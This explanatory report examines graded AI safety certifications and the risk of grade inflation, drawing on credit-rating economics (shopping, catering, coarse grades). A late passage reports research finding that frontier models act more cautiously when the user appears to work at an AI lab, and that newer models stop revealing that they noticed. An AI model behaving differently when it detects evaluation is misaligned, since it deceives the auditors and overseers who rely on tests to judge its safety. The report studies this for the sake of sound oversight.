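# Graded safety certifications for AI models and the risk of ratings-style inflation

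## What an AI safety grade is and who pays for it

An AI safety grade is a short published judgment of how safe an AI model is, how careful its developer is, or how strong the evidence is for either. Businesses that buy AI systems, insurers and governments want these grades because few of them can examine a model themselves. Much of the relevant information is confidential, and interpreting it takes specialists. Outside bodies have started to supply the grades, and often the developer being graded chooses and pays the grader. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that California lawmakers passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. A White House accord on AI also provides for independent assessments. This led Desai (2026), whose own firm sells such assessments, to ask in *Schellman CEO* who audits the auditors.

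Finance has long experience with grades paid for by the graded party, since credit rating agencies typically collect their fees from the companies whose bonds they grade. During the housing boom before the 2008 crisis, the agencies gave their top grade, AAA, to many structured securities, which are bonds built out of pools of loans such as mortgages. They later cut many of those grades, often to speculative levels. The Congressional Research Service (2024) reports that critics blame the fees for the high grades, while defenders say that the agencies expected house prices to hold up and that respected market observers expected the same.

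If fees biased the agencies' judgement, changing who pays should fix the problem. But a government-funded agency could have made the same mistake if the cause was a bad model of the housing market. Economists call this model risk, the chance that a grade is wrong because its method or assumptions are wrong. According to the same account, grades on ordinary corporate bonds did not go wrong in the same way, even though issuers paid for those too, which is hard to explain by fees alone.

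### The basic terms

A certifier is an outside body that examines a product or a company and publishes a verdict. Raters, auditors and evaluators are all certifiers. One example is METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, quotes a definition of certification as an independent body "stating that a system has successfully met some pre-established criteria". Establishing those criteria is the difficulty for AI. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reported in September 2026 that no standard yet exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves.

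Most certifiers publish a coarse grade, one with only a few possible values, such as pass or fail, A to E, or levels 1 to 4. It hides differences within each value, so a chatbot that barely meets a safety threshold gets the same "pass" as one that easily exceeds it. Under an issuer-pays arrangement, the graded party pays the certifier. The AI version is developer-pays, as when a company hires a testing firm to assess its new model before release.

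Rating shopping means seeking several verdicts or trials and using only the best, as when a developer commissions three evaluations and publishes only the most favorable one. Rating catering means that a certifier loosens its standard to win or keep a client, for instance by dropping its hardest test from the next contract. Either can cause grade inflation, a rise in grades that the underlying quality does not justify. For example, models might move from C to A over two years while users get as many harmful answers as before.

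Shopping differs from catering in that it requires no dishonesty from the certifier. Suppose three honest evaluators score a model whose true quality is 70 and, through ordinary error, arrive at 64, 70 and 76. If the developer publishes only the 76, the public record overstates the model's quality. Requiring developers to publish every score would fix this problem, but it would do little about catering, where all three scores may already be too generous.

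Researchers can sometimes tell shopping from catering in the data. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) studied collateralized debt obligations, a type of structured security sold in slices of differing risk. If issuers had only been shopping, a slice rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P should have been safer than a slice with a single AAA, since a missing second grade might mean the other agency had refused to give AAA. But the slices with two AAA grades defaulted more often. The agencies had also raised grades beyond what their own models supported when a competitor used more lenient assumptions, which looks like catering.

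### Four things an AI grade can measure

The phrase "AI safety grade" covers at least four different measurements, and each can drift upward by its own route.

Some schemes grade how a model performs on a test. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, sorts chatbots into five bands from "Poor" to "Excellent" based on their answers to hazardous prompts. Developers can inflate this kind of grade without changing how the model behaves outside the test, by training it on material that resembles the test or by trying many variants and submitting the best. Even without gaming, a score may not measure what assessors want it to measure. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that do so reliably.

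Companies' safety practices can be graded separately from their models, as in the AI Safety Index, where the nonprofit Future of Life Institute gives developers letter grades. These grades can become inflated when a company earns a better one by writing a better policy, whether or not its staff follow the policy when a release date is close. An outsider who sees only published documents is unlikely to notice if they don't. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that the third parties who grade companies' safety frameworks have so far made only limited use of non-public information.

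Other grades rate the hazard a model poses, which depends on what someone could do with it. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI judges whether its own models reach "High" or "Critical" capability in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. The flattering grade here is the low one, and inflation means rating a model's capability too low. A developer can get a low grade simply because the model holds back or because testers lack the time or skill to draw out what it can do, so careless testing helps the developer.

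Finally, a grade can describe how much confidence an audit deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, from "limited" to "very high" assurance. A high level doesn't imply good safety, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor. Inflation happens when an auditor claims more confidence than its access supported, for instance by presenting findings from a few weeks of querying one model as findings about the whole company. A buyer who reads "level 3" as "safer than level 2" makes a different mistake, which a marketing department might prefer not to correct.

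### What a bond rating is

A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and a bond rating is an agency's opinion of how likely the borrower is to repay in full and on time. The usual scale runs from AAA down to D, for default. The current definitions from S&P Global Ratings (2025) describe an AAA borrower's capacity to meet its commitments as "extremely strong", but do not attach a probability to the phrase. S&P Global Ratings' *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024) describes ratings as relative opinions that rank borrowers from strongest to weakest, not as guarantees. AAA bonds do sometimes default, according to the *Updated Investor Bulletin* from the SEC, the US securities regulator. The same rating can also mean different things in different markets. Corporate bonds, for example, have historically defaulted more often than municipal bonds with the same rating.

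Investors cannot check a bond's letter grade themselves, but they have sensible reasons to use it. Agencies get information from a borrower's management that the public never sees, and repeating the analysis would cost a small investor more than the investment could earn. Many funds also set a minimum grade in their own rules. The market treats BBB- as the lowest "investment grade", so a one-notch downgrade to BB+ can change who is willing to hold the bond. The issuer therefore has a strong interest in being rated BBB- or higher.

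The SEC does not check credit ratings for investors. US law bars it from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, and there is no agreed way to measure how accurate ratings are. Investors can see a record after the fact, because registered agencies must publish each year how often the bonds in each grade defaulted.

Brundage and colleagues expect a similar arrangement for AI, in which businesses and government agencies rely on shared outside assessments because they cannot evaluate the most advanced models themselves. If purchasing rules come to require a particular grade, that grade will serve as a cutoff for AI models, as BBB- does for bonds.

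### Who selects, who pays and who publishes

A party can influence a grade in three ways, by paying for it, choosing the certifier, or deciding whether anyone sees the result. The table shows the usual form of five arrangements, though real contracts mix them.

| Arrangement | Who selects the certifier | Who pays | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-pays | The developer | The developer | The certifier or the developer, on terms set in their contract |
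| User-pays | Users of the grade | Users, such as businesses that deploy the model | The certifier, often to paying users only |
| Insurer-pays | The insurer | The insurer, which can recover the cost in premiums | Possibly nobody; the insurer can use the verdict privately to set its price |
| Pooled fund | A regulator or the fund's administrator | Developers jointly, through a levy | The certifier or the fund, under the fund's rules |
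| Government | A government body, which may do the testing itself | Taxpayers | The government body, to the extent it chooses |

There is a real argument for having developers pay. A credit rating agency funded by issuers' fees can publish its ratings free to everyone, while one funded by subscriptions has to withhold them from non-subscribers. S&P Global Ratings, which has an obvious stake in the matter, adds that agencies working for subscribers may get less access to the borrower's management. Subscribers also have their own interests, since an investor who holds a bond would like its rating to stay high and one betting against the bond would prefer it low.

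In a pooled fund, developers still supply the money, but none of them can switch to another grader after a harsh verdict. An insurer loses money when a grade is too generous, so Brundage and colleagues consider insurers natural buyers of audits. That incentive is limited, because the insurer doesn't pay for damage beyond what the policy covers. Government testing removes the fee but does not guarantee that the public learns the result. Government evaluators still rarely publish reports, though the UK's AI Security Institute has been the most forthcoming. Brundage and colleagues recommend none of these models because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. Finance had supplied little such evidence by January 2012, when GAO's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2012), a report by the US Congress's audit office, counted seven proposals for paying rating agencies differently and found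 that nobody had implemented any of them.

For now, philanthropy and payments from AI companies together fund most AI assessment organisations. Philanthropy allows something close to what finance calls an unsolicited rating, a grade that the graded party neither requested nor paid for. But an assessor that takes no money from developers can still depend on them for resources. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR has said it takes no funding from the leading AI developers. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, which involved a rogue OpenAI agent, used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units in which developers bill for the use of a model. METR received no fee for its verdict, but according to Stan, the investigation ran on credits that OpenAI paid for.

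Evaluators may depend on developers more for access than for money. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit of one system, lasting from a few weeks to a few months, could cost $300,000 to $600,000, a small sum for a leading developer. But only the developer can give an evaluator early access to its next model, and it does so voluntarily and on terms it negotiates. An evaluator with no fee at stake therefore still has a reason to soften a finding.

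### Where the comparison with bonds may break

The bond market is far larger than the frontier AI market. According to SEC (2025), ten registered US agencies had 2,113,208 ratings outstanding at the end of 2023, 94% of them issued by the three largest. The ten agencies employed 5,460 credit analysts. A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred specialists outside those companies evaluate them. A large rating agency can usually withstand losing one borrower, but an AI evaluator that loses one developer may lose access to much of the field it studies, which should make catering to developers more tempting. But each frontier model attracts far more public attention than a typical bond, so a flattering report on a famous model is more likely to embarrass its author.

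Bonds also default often enough for ratings to be checked against outcomes. According to S&P Global's investor pages, an average of 0.34% of corporate issuers rated AAA defaulted within five years over 1981 to 2024. For structured securities with the same rating, the figure was 3.49% over 1976 to 2024, roughly ten times as high. Nobody can yet make this comparison for AI grades, because there aren't thousands of graded models with known outcomes, and experts disagree even about which outcomes to count. Models also change too quickly for a five-year record to form. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Inflated AI grades could therefore persist for a long time before anyone had the statistics to detect them.

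The last difference, that an AI model can act differently when it is being examined, has no real counterpart in finance. A borrower can doctor its accounts, but a bond does not change its behaviour when an analyst looks at it. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but when the user seemed to work at an AI lab, the answers tended to be more cautious and the reasoning longer and more critical. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer models no longer do this, which makes the behaviour harder to detect.

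Even a certifier with no conflict of interest could be misled this way, and changing who pays would not help. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behavior when it has not detected the audit. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, doubts that random sampling of AI interactions is enough, because it can reveal a problem only after it occurs.

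## Economic models of why certifiers issue coarse grades

Certifiers often measure quality precisely but publish only a coarse grade. For example, a third party must measure an appliance's energy use before the appliance can carry the US government's Energy Star label, but the label shows only that it met a threshold. Coarsening a result takes extra work and seems to make the certificate less useful, so economists have asked why certifiers do it. They disagree about whether coarse grades mainly benefit the certifier, the seller or the public.

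In most of these models, a seller (the graded party) offers something whose quality buyers cannot see. A certifier can examine it for a fee, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. Buyers also draw conclusions about quality when a seller shows no certificate.

### A monopolist that reveals almost nothing

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, modeled a single certifier that publicly commits to what it will disclose about sellers who know their own quality. Lizzeri showed that, in a class of such markets, the certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and that it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

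Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, buyers pay one dollar per point of expected quality, and they assume an uncertified seller has quality 0. If the certifier accepts every seller and reveals nothing else, buyers expect a certified seller to have the average quality, 50, and will pay $50. Every seller would pay any fee below $50 rather than go without a certificate and earn nothing, so the certifier can charge just under $50 and sell to the whole market. A seller of quality 95 and a seller of quality 5 both hand over almost all their revenue, and buyers can't tell them apart.

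The result depends on buyers being pessimistic about uncertified sellers. Stahl and Strausz (2017) explain that when sellers rather than buyers pay for certification, a missing certificate suggests that the seller has something to hide. In the example every seller has a certificate, so buyers never meet an uncertified seller who could prove them wrong. Lizzeri's certifier can also turn away the worst sellers, which gives buyers some reason for pessimism.

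This certifier would earn much less from exact scores if it charged everyone the same fee, because a seller at 10 will not pay 50 for a certificate showing 10. Its most profitable fee would be 25. Only sellers above 50 would apply, and revenue would fall from 50 to 12.5 per seller in the market.

The certifier could avoid this loss by charging each seller according to its grade. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, prove that a certifier can earn its maximum profit with either grade-based or flat fees, but must disclose less if the fee is flat. This is a drawback of flat fees, which reformers like because they remove an obvious temptation to award high grades. Pollrich and Strausz assume an honest certifier, so their model cannot be used to weigh the reduced temptation against the lost detail.

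Lizzeri finds that competition between certifiers can undo this result and lead to full revelation. A rival could offer the seller at 95 an exact certificate for 30, leaving that seller with 65. Once the best sellers leave, the uninformative certificate is worth less than 50. The result also changes when sellers choose how much quality to provide, because a certificate that every seller receives gives none of them a reason to improve. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001), the certifier reveals enough to raise quality, though not to the level that fully informed buyers would bring about.

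The certifier's problem changes again when sellers do not know their own quality. Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues (2020), in *How to Sell Hard Information*, studied a certifier that wants revenue it can count on whatever buyers believe about uncertified sellers. The best test for this purpose is noisy but has a continuum of possible scores, rather than only pass and fail.

Such a certifier can earn more by splitting its evidence into pieces, according to *Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel, 2026). In their example, a plot of land is worth 1 if the ground is stable, which has a probability of 3/4, and 0 otherwise. If builders expect no report, the plot sells for 3/4 without one. A good report adds only 1/4 to that price, and the report is good three times in four, so the owner will pay at most 3/16 for it. Now suppose the ground is unstable only if it fails both of two separate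 tests, and it fails each one half the time. An engineer can sell the two reports for just under 1/8 each, and the owner will always want both, so the engineer earns nearly 1/4. As the number of pieces grows, the best tests come to reveal the asset's value completely.

Splitting does not help the engineer if the ground is stable only when it passes both tests. AI safety is often like this, since a chatbot that refuses to help with cyberattacks is still dangerous if it gives out instructions for weapons.

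### What happens at a grade boundary

If a certifier uses letter grades on the same 0-to-100 scale, with A starting at 80 and B covering 60 to 80, buyers value an A at 90 and a B at 70, the averages of the two bands. A seller that improves from 79 to 80 therefore gains 20, while one that improves from 81 to 99 gains nothing because buyers cannot see the difference.

Suppose a seller gains 20 from reaching the 80-point cutoff for an A, and each point of improvement costs it 2. A seller at 75 can reach the cutoff by spending 10, so it improves. A seller at 65 would have to spend 30, so it stays where it is. The break-even score is 70, so every seller between 70 and 80 moves to exactly 80, which leaves a gap in the scores below the cutoff and a spike at it. Researchers have found this pattern, called threshold bunching, in pollution audits. Sellers above the cutoff can also add to the spike.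 If maintaining a score of 95 costs money, a seller can let it fall to 80 and keep its A.

Buyers who understand this will expect lower quality from both grades, but sellers still have an incentive to inflate their scores. Suppose the sellers between 70 and 80 raised their scores without improving their true quality, for instance by training their models on material that resembles the test. Three in ten sellers would then have an A instead of two in ten. True quality would average 85 among the As and 65 among the remaining Bs, leaving aside any sellers who climb into B from below. The gap between the grades would still be 20, and buyers would assume that a seller at 75 that had not inflated its score was a 65.

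Bunching can also reflect real improvement. With exact scores, no seller would have had a reason to improve, because each extra point would have cost 2 and raised the seller's price by only 1. A grade boundary concentrates the reward at one score, so sellers just below it have a strong reason to improve and the rest have none. The spike alone does not show whether sellers did real work, gamed the test or retook it until they passed, or whether the certifier nudged a 78 up to an 80.

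### When coarse grades tell buyers more

The best case for coarse grades comes from Harbaugh and Rasmusen's *Coarse Grades* (2014). Their certifier wants only to inform the public, not to make a profit. Sellers know their own quality, and applying takes time and effort. A mediocre seller will not apply if the grade would reveal that it is mediocre, but it may apply for a "pass" that it shares with better sellers. Coarse grades therefore give buyers less detail about sellers who would have applied anyway, but some information about sellers who would otherwise have stayed away.

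Harbaugh and Rasmusen compare exact scores and pass-fail grades with an "honors" scheme, in which the certifier publishes exact scores for the best applicants and a plain pass for those in the middle. Suppose applying costs a seller the equivalent of 40 points of quality. Under exact grading, only sellers above 80 apply, and buyers cannot tell the rest apart. With a pass mark of 50, every seller in the top half applies. The honors scheme does better still, with passes from 40 and exact scores from 80. The table applies their formulas to the 0-to-100 scale and gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in buyers' estimates of quality.

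| Grading scheme | Error when applying costs 10 points | Error when applying costs 40 points |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 2.6 | 20.7 |
| Pass-fail | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Honors | 1.3 | 10.3 |

In this example, pass-fail beats exact scores only when applying costs more than about 31 points, almost a third of the range of quality. So the argument gives little support to pass-fail grades where testing is cheap. But Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that whenever applying costs something, some coarser scheme is more informative than exact grading. With other distributions of quality, pass-fail can beat honors. Several letter grades can work best when buyers already know that some sellers come from a stronger group than others.

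All of this assumes that sellers can refuse to take part. Among environmental labels in developed countries, Harbaugh and Rasmusen found fine or exact grades in only 5 of 174 voluntary schemes but in all 5 mandatory ones. They did not test the pattern formally, and it may arise because governments prefer to mandate labels for things that are easy to measure. Still, if a law required every AI developer to be graded, weak developers could not opt out, and certifiers would no longer have this reason to withhold exact scores.

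*Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for sellers who do not know their own quality. A profit-seeking certifier with a very precise test charges so much that only some sellers take it. Sellers with bad results can then hide among those who never took the test. A regulator can get more information to buyers by making the test less precise, because the fee falls and more sellers take it. Asseyer and Weksler point out that only about half of US municipal bonds carry a credit rating, which is given on a scale of around 20 steps. The much coarser Energy Star label covers 96% of the US dishwasher market. Bonds and dishwashers differ in many ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

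### Coarseness as a limit on exaggeration

The models so far assume a truthful certifier. *Information reliability and welfare* (Goel and Thakor, 2015) drops that assumption. Its rating agency cares about both issuers, who want high ratings, and investors, who want accurate ones. The agency would like to inflate its ratings somewhat, but it prefers an unbiased rating to a heavily inflated one. Coarse grades emerge because they make the smallest possible exaggeration larger than the agency wants.

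Economists use "cheap talk" to mean statements that cost nothing to make and that nobody can verify. In a simplified example, a rater's grades are cheap talk, and the rater always wants buyers to think quality is 5 points higher than it is. On a 100-point scale, it would report a 60 as 65, buyers would learn to subtract 5, and the rater would add more, until buyers could learn nothing from the scores. Suppose instead that the rater has only two grades, "low" for sellers below 40 and "high" for the rest, which buyers value at 20 and 70. The rater would like buyers to value a seller at 35 as a 40. "Low" is 20 points away from that and "high" is 30 points away, so the rater honestly reports "low". A more biased rater needs a coarser scale, and once the bias reaches 25 points, buyers learn nothing even from two grades.

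Forcing a biased rater to use a finer scale would not give buyers finer information, because the extra grades would only let the rater exaggerate by small amounts. A regulator would have to reduce the bias first.

Goel and Thakor also find that competition among agencies can make ratings coarser, whereas Lizzeri found that it can lead to full disclosure. In *Can information imprecision be valuable?*, Biswas, Koufopoulos and Thakor find that competition can make ratings more or less precise, and that coarse ratings are sometimes best for society. Theory therefore gives no general answer on whether more AI evaluators would mean more detailed grades. Brundage and colleagues worry instead that auditors competing for developers' contracts will end up "rubber stamping". Lizzeri's model leaves this out because its certifiers compete only over how much to reveal, not over how lenient to be.

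### Tough certifiers, lenient certifiers and hidden rejections

Buyers can also end up with coarse information because each certifier sets a single bar. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) models a market in which tough certifiers pass only high-quality products and lenient ones pass everything that is fit to sell. Sellers do not know their quality at first. Its main example is academic publishing, where an author tries a top journal first and then moves down the ranking, and almost no journal reveals whom it rejected. Similarly, a bond issuer that disliked a proposed rating could pay the agency a "break-up fee", and the rating might never appear.

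Suppose half the products fit for sale are worth 100 and half are worth 40, and that the delay of going to a second certifier costs a seller a tenth of the final price. If every seller goes straight to the lenient certifier, buyers pay 70 for a product with its certificate. But a single seller does better by trying the tough certifier first. Half the time it gets 100, and otherwise it falls back on the lenient certificate and gets 63 after the delay, for an average of 81.5. So all the sellers try the tough certifier first. Buyers then realise that only rejected sellers hold lenient certificates, and pay 40 for their products. The average payoff drops to 68, below the 70 sellers would get if they all went straight to the lenient certifier. No seller gains by switching back alone, because its product would now sell for only 40.

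A rule that made certifiers publish rejections would change this. A seller that failed the tough test could no longer pass for one that never took it, so trying the tough certifier would be worth 68 even if no other seller tried it. Sellers would instead choose the lenient certifier for a sure 70. But buyers would then see only lenient certificates and couldn't tell the 100s from the 40s.

Making developers publish every score is the obvious remedy for rating shopping, but they might respond by avoiding the hardest evaluators. Farhi and colleagues conclude that such a rule never hurts sellers in their model but can leave buyers less informed, and can lower quality when sellers choose how much to invest in it. This conclusion depends on buyers being able to work out what a lenient certificate means. Farhi and colleagues say the case for disclosure is stronger when buyers are naive.

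In this model, rejections stay hidden because sellers choose their certifiers, and the result holds even if buyers pay the fees. An AI certification scheme funded by users would have the same problem if developers still picked the evaluator.

Impatience also makes sellers more likely to go straight to a lenient certifier. If the delay cost half the price instead of a tenth, a seller in the example would expect only 67.5 from trying the tough certifier first, so all sellers would start with the lenient one. AI developers racing to release a model may well be this impatient. But in the economic model, impatience also makes certifiers more likely to offer several grades at once, provided that fine grading is cheap and sellers do not fear detailed grades.

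### What the payer wants to measure

Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings*, study the content of a rating instead of its coarseness. In their model, a rating combines a signal about the effort of a company's insiders with a signal about the company's underlying type, such as its technology, and the rater chooses how much weight to give each.

In the model, investors who buy a rating to trade on it want only the signal about the company's type, because they already anticipate how much effort the insiders will make. The insiders prefer a mixture of signals about type and effort. They may have to sell their shares early, and a rating that reflects effort gives them a reason to work harder, because doing so raises the price they get. When the uncertainty about the company's type is about equal to the noise in each signal, a rating that the company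 pays for puts about 59% of the weight on effort. Issuer payment therefore encourages effort, a benefit its critics tend to miss. The threat of a new competitor can reduce this benefit by leading the existing rater to put less weight on effort, even if the competitor never enters.

For an AI company, the effort signal might be its safety practices and the type signal the hazard its technology poses. The grade would then give more weight to practices if developers paid for it, and more to hazard if investors did. But the main model doesn't include the possibility that a rater inflates grades to please its client, so it shows a benefit of developer payment while leaving out critics' main concern.

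### How well the assumptions fit AI developers

Lizzeri's extreme result requires buyers who treat a missing certificate as a sign of the worst quality. Customers of AI companies currently buy models that no outside body has certified, so a certifier that revealed nothing could charge developers very little. That could change if insurers or government purchasers begin to require a certificate, because developers would then pay for one regardless of what it revealed. Lizzeri's certifier also sets its own terms, while AI evaluators have to negotiate with developers for access. If AI certificates turn out vague, developers' preferences are a more likely cause than certifiers' market power.

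How much a developer knows about its own quality depends on what the certifier is grading. A company can find out whether its staff follow its safety policy, so the economic models with informed sellers suit grades for safety practices. It knows less about what a skilled attacker could do with its AI system, or how the system behaves when it does not detect a test. The economic models with uninformed sellers fit grades on those questions better.

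The participation argument for coarse grades is weakest for large developers taking routine tests. Even the fee for a full audit would be small next to a leading developer's other spending, though a small company might struggle to pay it. An audit that delayed a release or exposed confidential information could cost a large developer much more than the fee. A certifier could therefore reasonably publish exact scores for cheap automated tests and coarser verdicts for audits that require deep access.

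Harbaugh and Rasmusen warn that their model does not suit products that a single flaw can disqualify, such as one containing a hazardous chemical. Dangerous capabilities in AI are a similar case, because a high average score across many tests does not make an AI model safe if it can help someone build a biological weapon.

Most of these economic models also hold quality fixed, but a developer can retrain its AI model between tests, which makes the boundary example particularly relevant to AI. When points are easier to gain, sellers further below the boundary will find it worthwhile to reach it. If developers can easily raise scores by training on test-like material, the A band could fill with AI models that are no safer than before.

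Finally, buyers in these economic models care about the average quality of products with a given grade. The victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have bought anything from the developer, so the price of its AI model need not reflect the harm to them. The average is also a poor guide to severe harms. If a few AI models in the A band cause most of the damage, they will probably be the ones scoring near 80, where models tend to bunch.

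## Economic models of rating shopping and inflation

Most economic models of coarse grades assume that a certifier measures quality correctly. But real tests contain errors, and those errors are enough to inflate grades if sellers can choose which results buyers see.

### How honest certifiers produce inflated grades

In a simple model, each certifier reports a product's true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation s. A single score is then correct on average, but the higher of two scores exceeds the true quality by an average of 0.56s, the highest of three by 0.85s, and the highest of five by 1.16s. If s is 6 points on a 100-point scale, a developer that publishes only the best of three scores gains about 5 points on average. A developer can get the same gain from a single certifier by retaking a noisy test and publishing only the best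 score.

The effect on a pass-fail grade can be larger than it seems. The table compares an AI model half a standard deviation below the pass mark with one half a standard deviation above it.

| What the developer needs | Chance of passing, 0.5s below the mark | Chance of passing, 0.5s above the mark |
|---|---|---|
| A pass from one certifier | 31% | 69% |
| A pass from at least one of two | 52% | 90% |
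| A pass from at least one of three | 67% | 97% |
| A pass from all three | 3% | 33% |
| An average of three scores above the mark | 19% | 81% |

A developer who can try three certifiers is more likely than not to get a pass for an AI model that deserves to fail. Requiring a pass from all three would block nearly all such models, but also two-thirds of the models that deserve to pass. Averaging the scores reduces both kinds of mistake, but only if the developer discloses every score.

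These figures overstate the gain from shopping if certifiers tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two certifiers have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both rely on the same public benchmarks, the gain from the best of three falls from 0.85s to 0.60s.

The gain also grows in proportion to s, so shopping helps issuers most where honest certifiers disagree most. Skreta and Veldkamp used this in 2009 to explain the timing of rating inflation. Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, so payment alone could not explain why an upward bias appeared only in the years before the crisis. They argue that growing complexity triggered it. Agencies that examine a simple bond reach nearly the same forecast, so the issuer gains little by shopping. As securities became more complicated, honest forecasts spread further apart and the best one became more flattering.

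Ordinary corporate bonds show a milder version of this. In *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, Kronlund estimated how generous each agency tends to be toward each company and found that new bonds are more likely to carry ratings from the agencies that favor the company. The pattern is strongest among bonds with only one rating, and the evidence of shopping is strongest among complex bonds. Issuers also often delay a less favorable rating until after selling the bond.

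AI evaluation probably resembles the complex end of this range, since evaluators without an agreed standard can honestly disagree by a wide margin.

### When buyers know that sellers shop

One reply is that buyers can learn to discount inflated scores. If they knew that every developer published the best of three scores, they could subtract 0.85s from each. Their typical error would be about 0.75s, smaller than the error in a single honest score, because the best of three still carries some information from the other two.

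The discount works less well if buyers do not know how many verdicts each developer sought. Suppose half of developers seek one verdict and half seek three. Buyers who subtract the average bias, 0.42s, will on average underrate developers in the first group and overrate those in the second by that amount.

Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, modeled a market where everyone understands this. An issuer can approach two honest raters in turn and decide which ratings to publish. The issuer initially knows no more about its project than investors do. In their numerical example, put into dollars, a project costs $100 and returns $200 if it is good and nothing if it is bad. 40% of projects are good, and each rater is right 90% of the time.

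One high rating raises the chance that a project is good to 86%, so investors would pay $171 for it. Two high ratings raise the chance to 98% and the price to $196. If the raters disagree, the two ratings cancel out. The project is then worth $80, which is less than it costs, so it should not go ahead.

If an issuer already has one high rating and investors don't expect it to get another, a second rating would be worth about $4 to society, because it would sometimes prevent a bad investment. It would be worth almost $20 to the issuer, which can publish the rating if it is high and hide it if it is low. Issuers therefore want to buy ratings even when producing them costs more than the information is worth to society.

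Investors respond by paying less for a project with a single high rating. In one equilibrium that Sangiorgi and Spatt calculate, an issuer with a high first rating seeks a second one 68% of the time, which implies that a project with a single high rating sells for about $143 instead of $171. This discount lets investors break even on average, but it doesn't stop bad projects from being funded. An issuer hiding a low rating spends $100 on a project worth $80 and sells it for $143, while an issuer that never shopped gets $28 too little. Projects with a single high rating fail 29% of the time, compared with 14% if issuers published every rating.

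Sangiorgi and Spatt's remedy is to let investors see which raters an issuer has approached. If a rater was approached but no rating appeared, investors would take that as a sign of a low rating, so the issuer would have to publish every rating it bought. Because only the contact must be disclosed, the remedy could be useful for AI even if some evaluation findings had to stay confidential. A public list of every evaluation a developer commissioned would make shopping harder, but it would not catch a developer that privately ran an evaluator's tests before deciding whether to commission an evaluation.

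Raters may oppose such a list. In Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, a rater can charge more for a rating that the issuer can hide, so raters choose secrecy if the decision is theirs. Farhi and colleagues were less optimistic about disclosure because sellers in their model can avoid the tough certifiers. The two raters in Sangiorgi and Spatt's model apply the same standard, so issuers can't choose a more lenient one.

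### When certifiers bend their own standards

The evidence from Griffin and colleagues suggests that rating agencies also loosened their standards before the crisis. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models raters that may lie. The rater examines an investment and proposes a grade, and the issuer pays only if it publishes that grade. Since no issuer pays to publish a bad grade, an honest rater earns nothing from a bad investment. Sophisticated investors understand these incentives, but "trusting" investors take grades at face value. A smart investor may still be trusting if they have little reason to investigate, like a pension fund manager whose pay barely depends on returns.

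A rater that lies damages its reputation only if the investment later defaults. Suppose the rater's private assessment is right 90% of the time, a bad investment defaults 20% of the time, and exposure would cost the rater $10 million in future profits. The expected cost of calling a bad investment good is then 0.9 × 0.2 × $10 million, or $1.8 million, and the rater will lie for any larger fee. In a boom, the default rate might fall to 5% and the expected cost to $450,000. Booms also bring in more investors who trust ratings, which raises the fee an issuer will pay for a good grade. Bolton and colleagues therefore expect the most ratings inflation in booms.

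In this model, a more accurate rater is not necessarily more honest, because accuracy makes a lie more likely to be discovered but also makes trusting investors pay more for investments with good grades. Raters also have more reason to inflate grades for large or repeat customers, and any leading AI developer would be both.

Bolton and colleagues find that society is better off with one honest rater than with two, as long as there are enough trusting investors to make shopping worthwhile. Suppose honest raters mistake a bad investment for a good one 20% of the time. The issuer of a bad investment then has a 20% chance of a good grade with one rater, but a 36% chance of at least one good grade with two. It can show the good grade to trusting investors and hide any bad one.

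Competition can still help by lowering fees. A second good grade adds less to an investment's price than the first, so each of two competing raters can charge less than a monopolist could, and a smaller fee gives them less reason to inflate grades. Two honest raters are better for society than one that inflates. But this benefit appears only when there are few trusting investors. It disappears in a two-period version of the model, where a rater's reputation is worth only the profits it can earn in the second period, because competition then lowers the value of a reputation as much as it lowers the temptation to lie.

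Bolton and colleagues recommend requiring issuers to pay before they learn the grade, so that raters gain nothing by inflating it, and requiring raters to publish every grade, so that issuers cannot hide the bad ones. Either rule alone leaves the other problem in place. Even under both rules, a rater that already has its fee can save money by doing careless work, so Bolton and colleagues also want regulators to check the quality of raters' methods.

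The model also makes lying easier to punish than it is in practice. After a default, investors in the model can tell whether the rater lied or made an honest mistake. An AI evaluator that missed a dangerous capability could plausibly blame the difficulty of the test, and outsiders often couldn't prove otherwise.

### When reputation keeps certifiers honest

Rating agencies have long told critics that lax grades would destroy the reputation their business depends on. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, tested this argument in a model where a rater's reputation grows or collapses with its record. They found that concern for reputation disciplines a rater less when more of its business comes from complex products.

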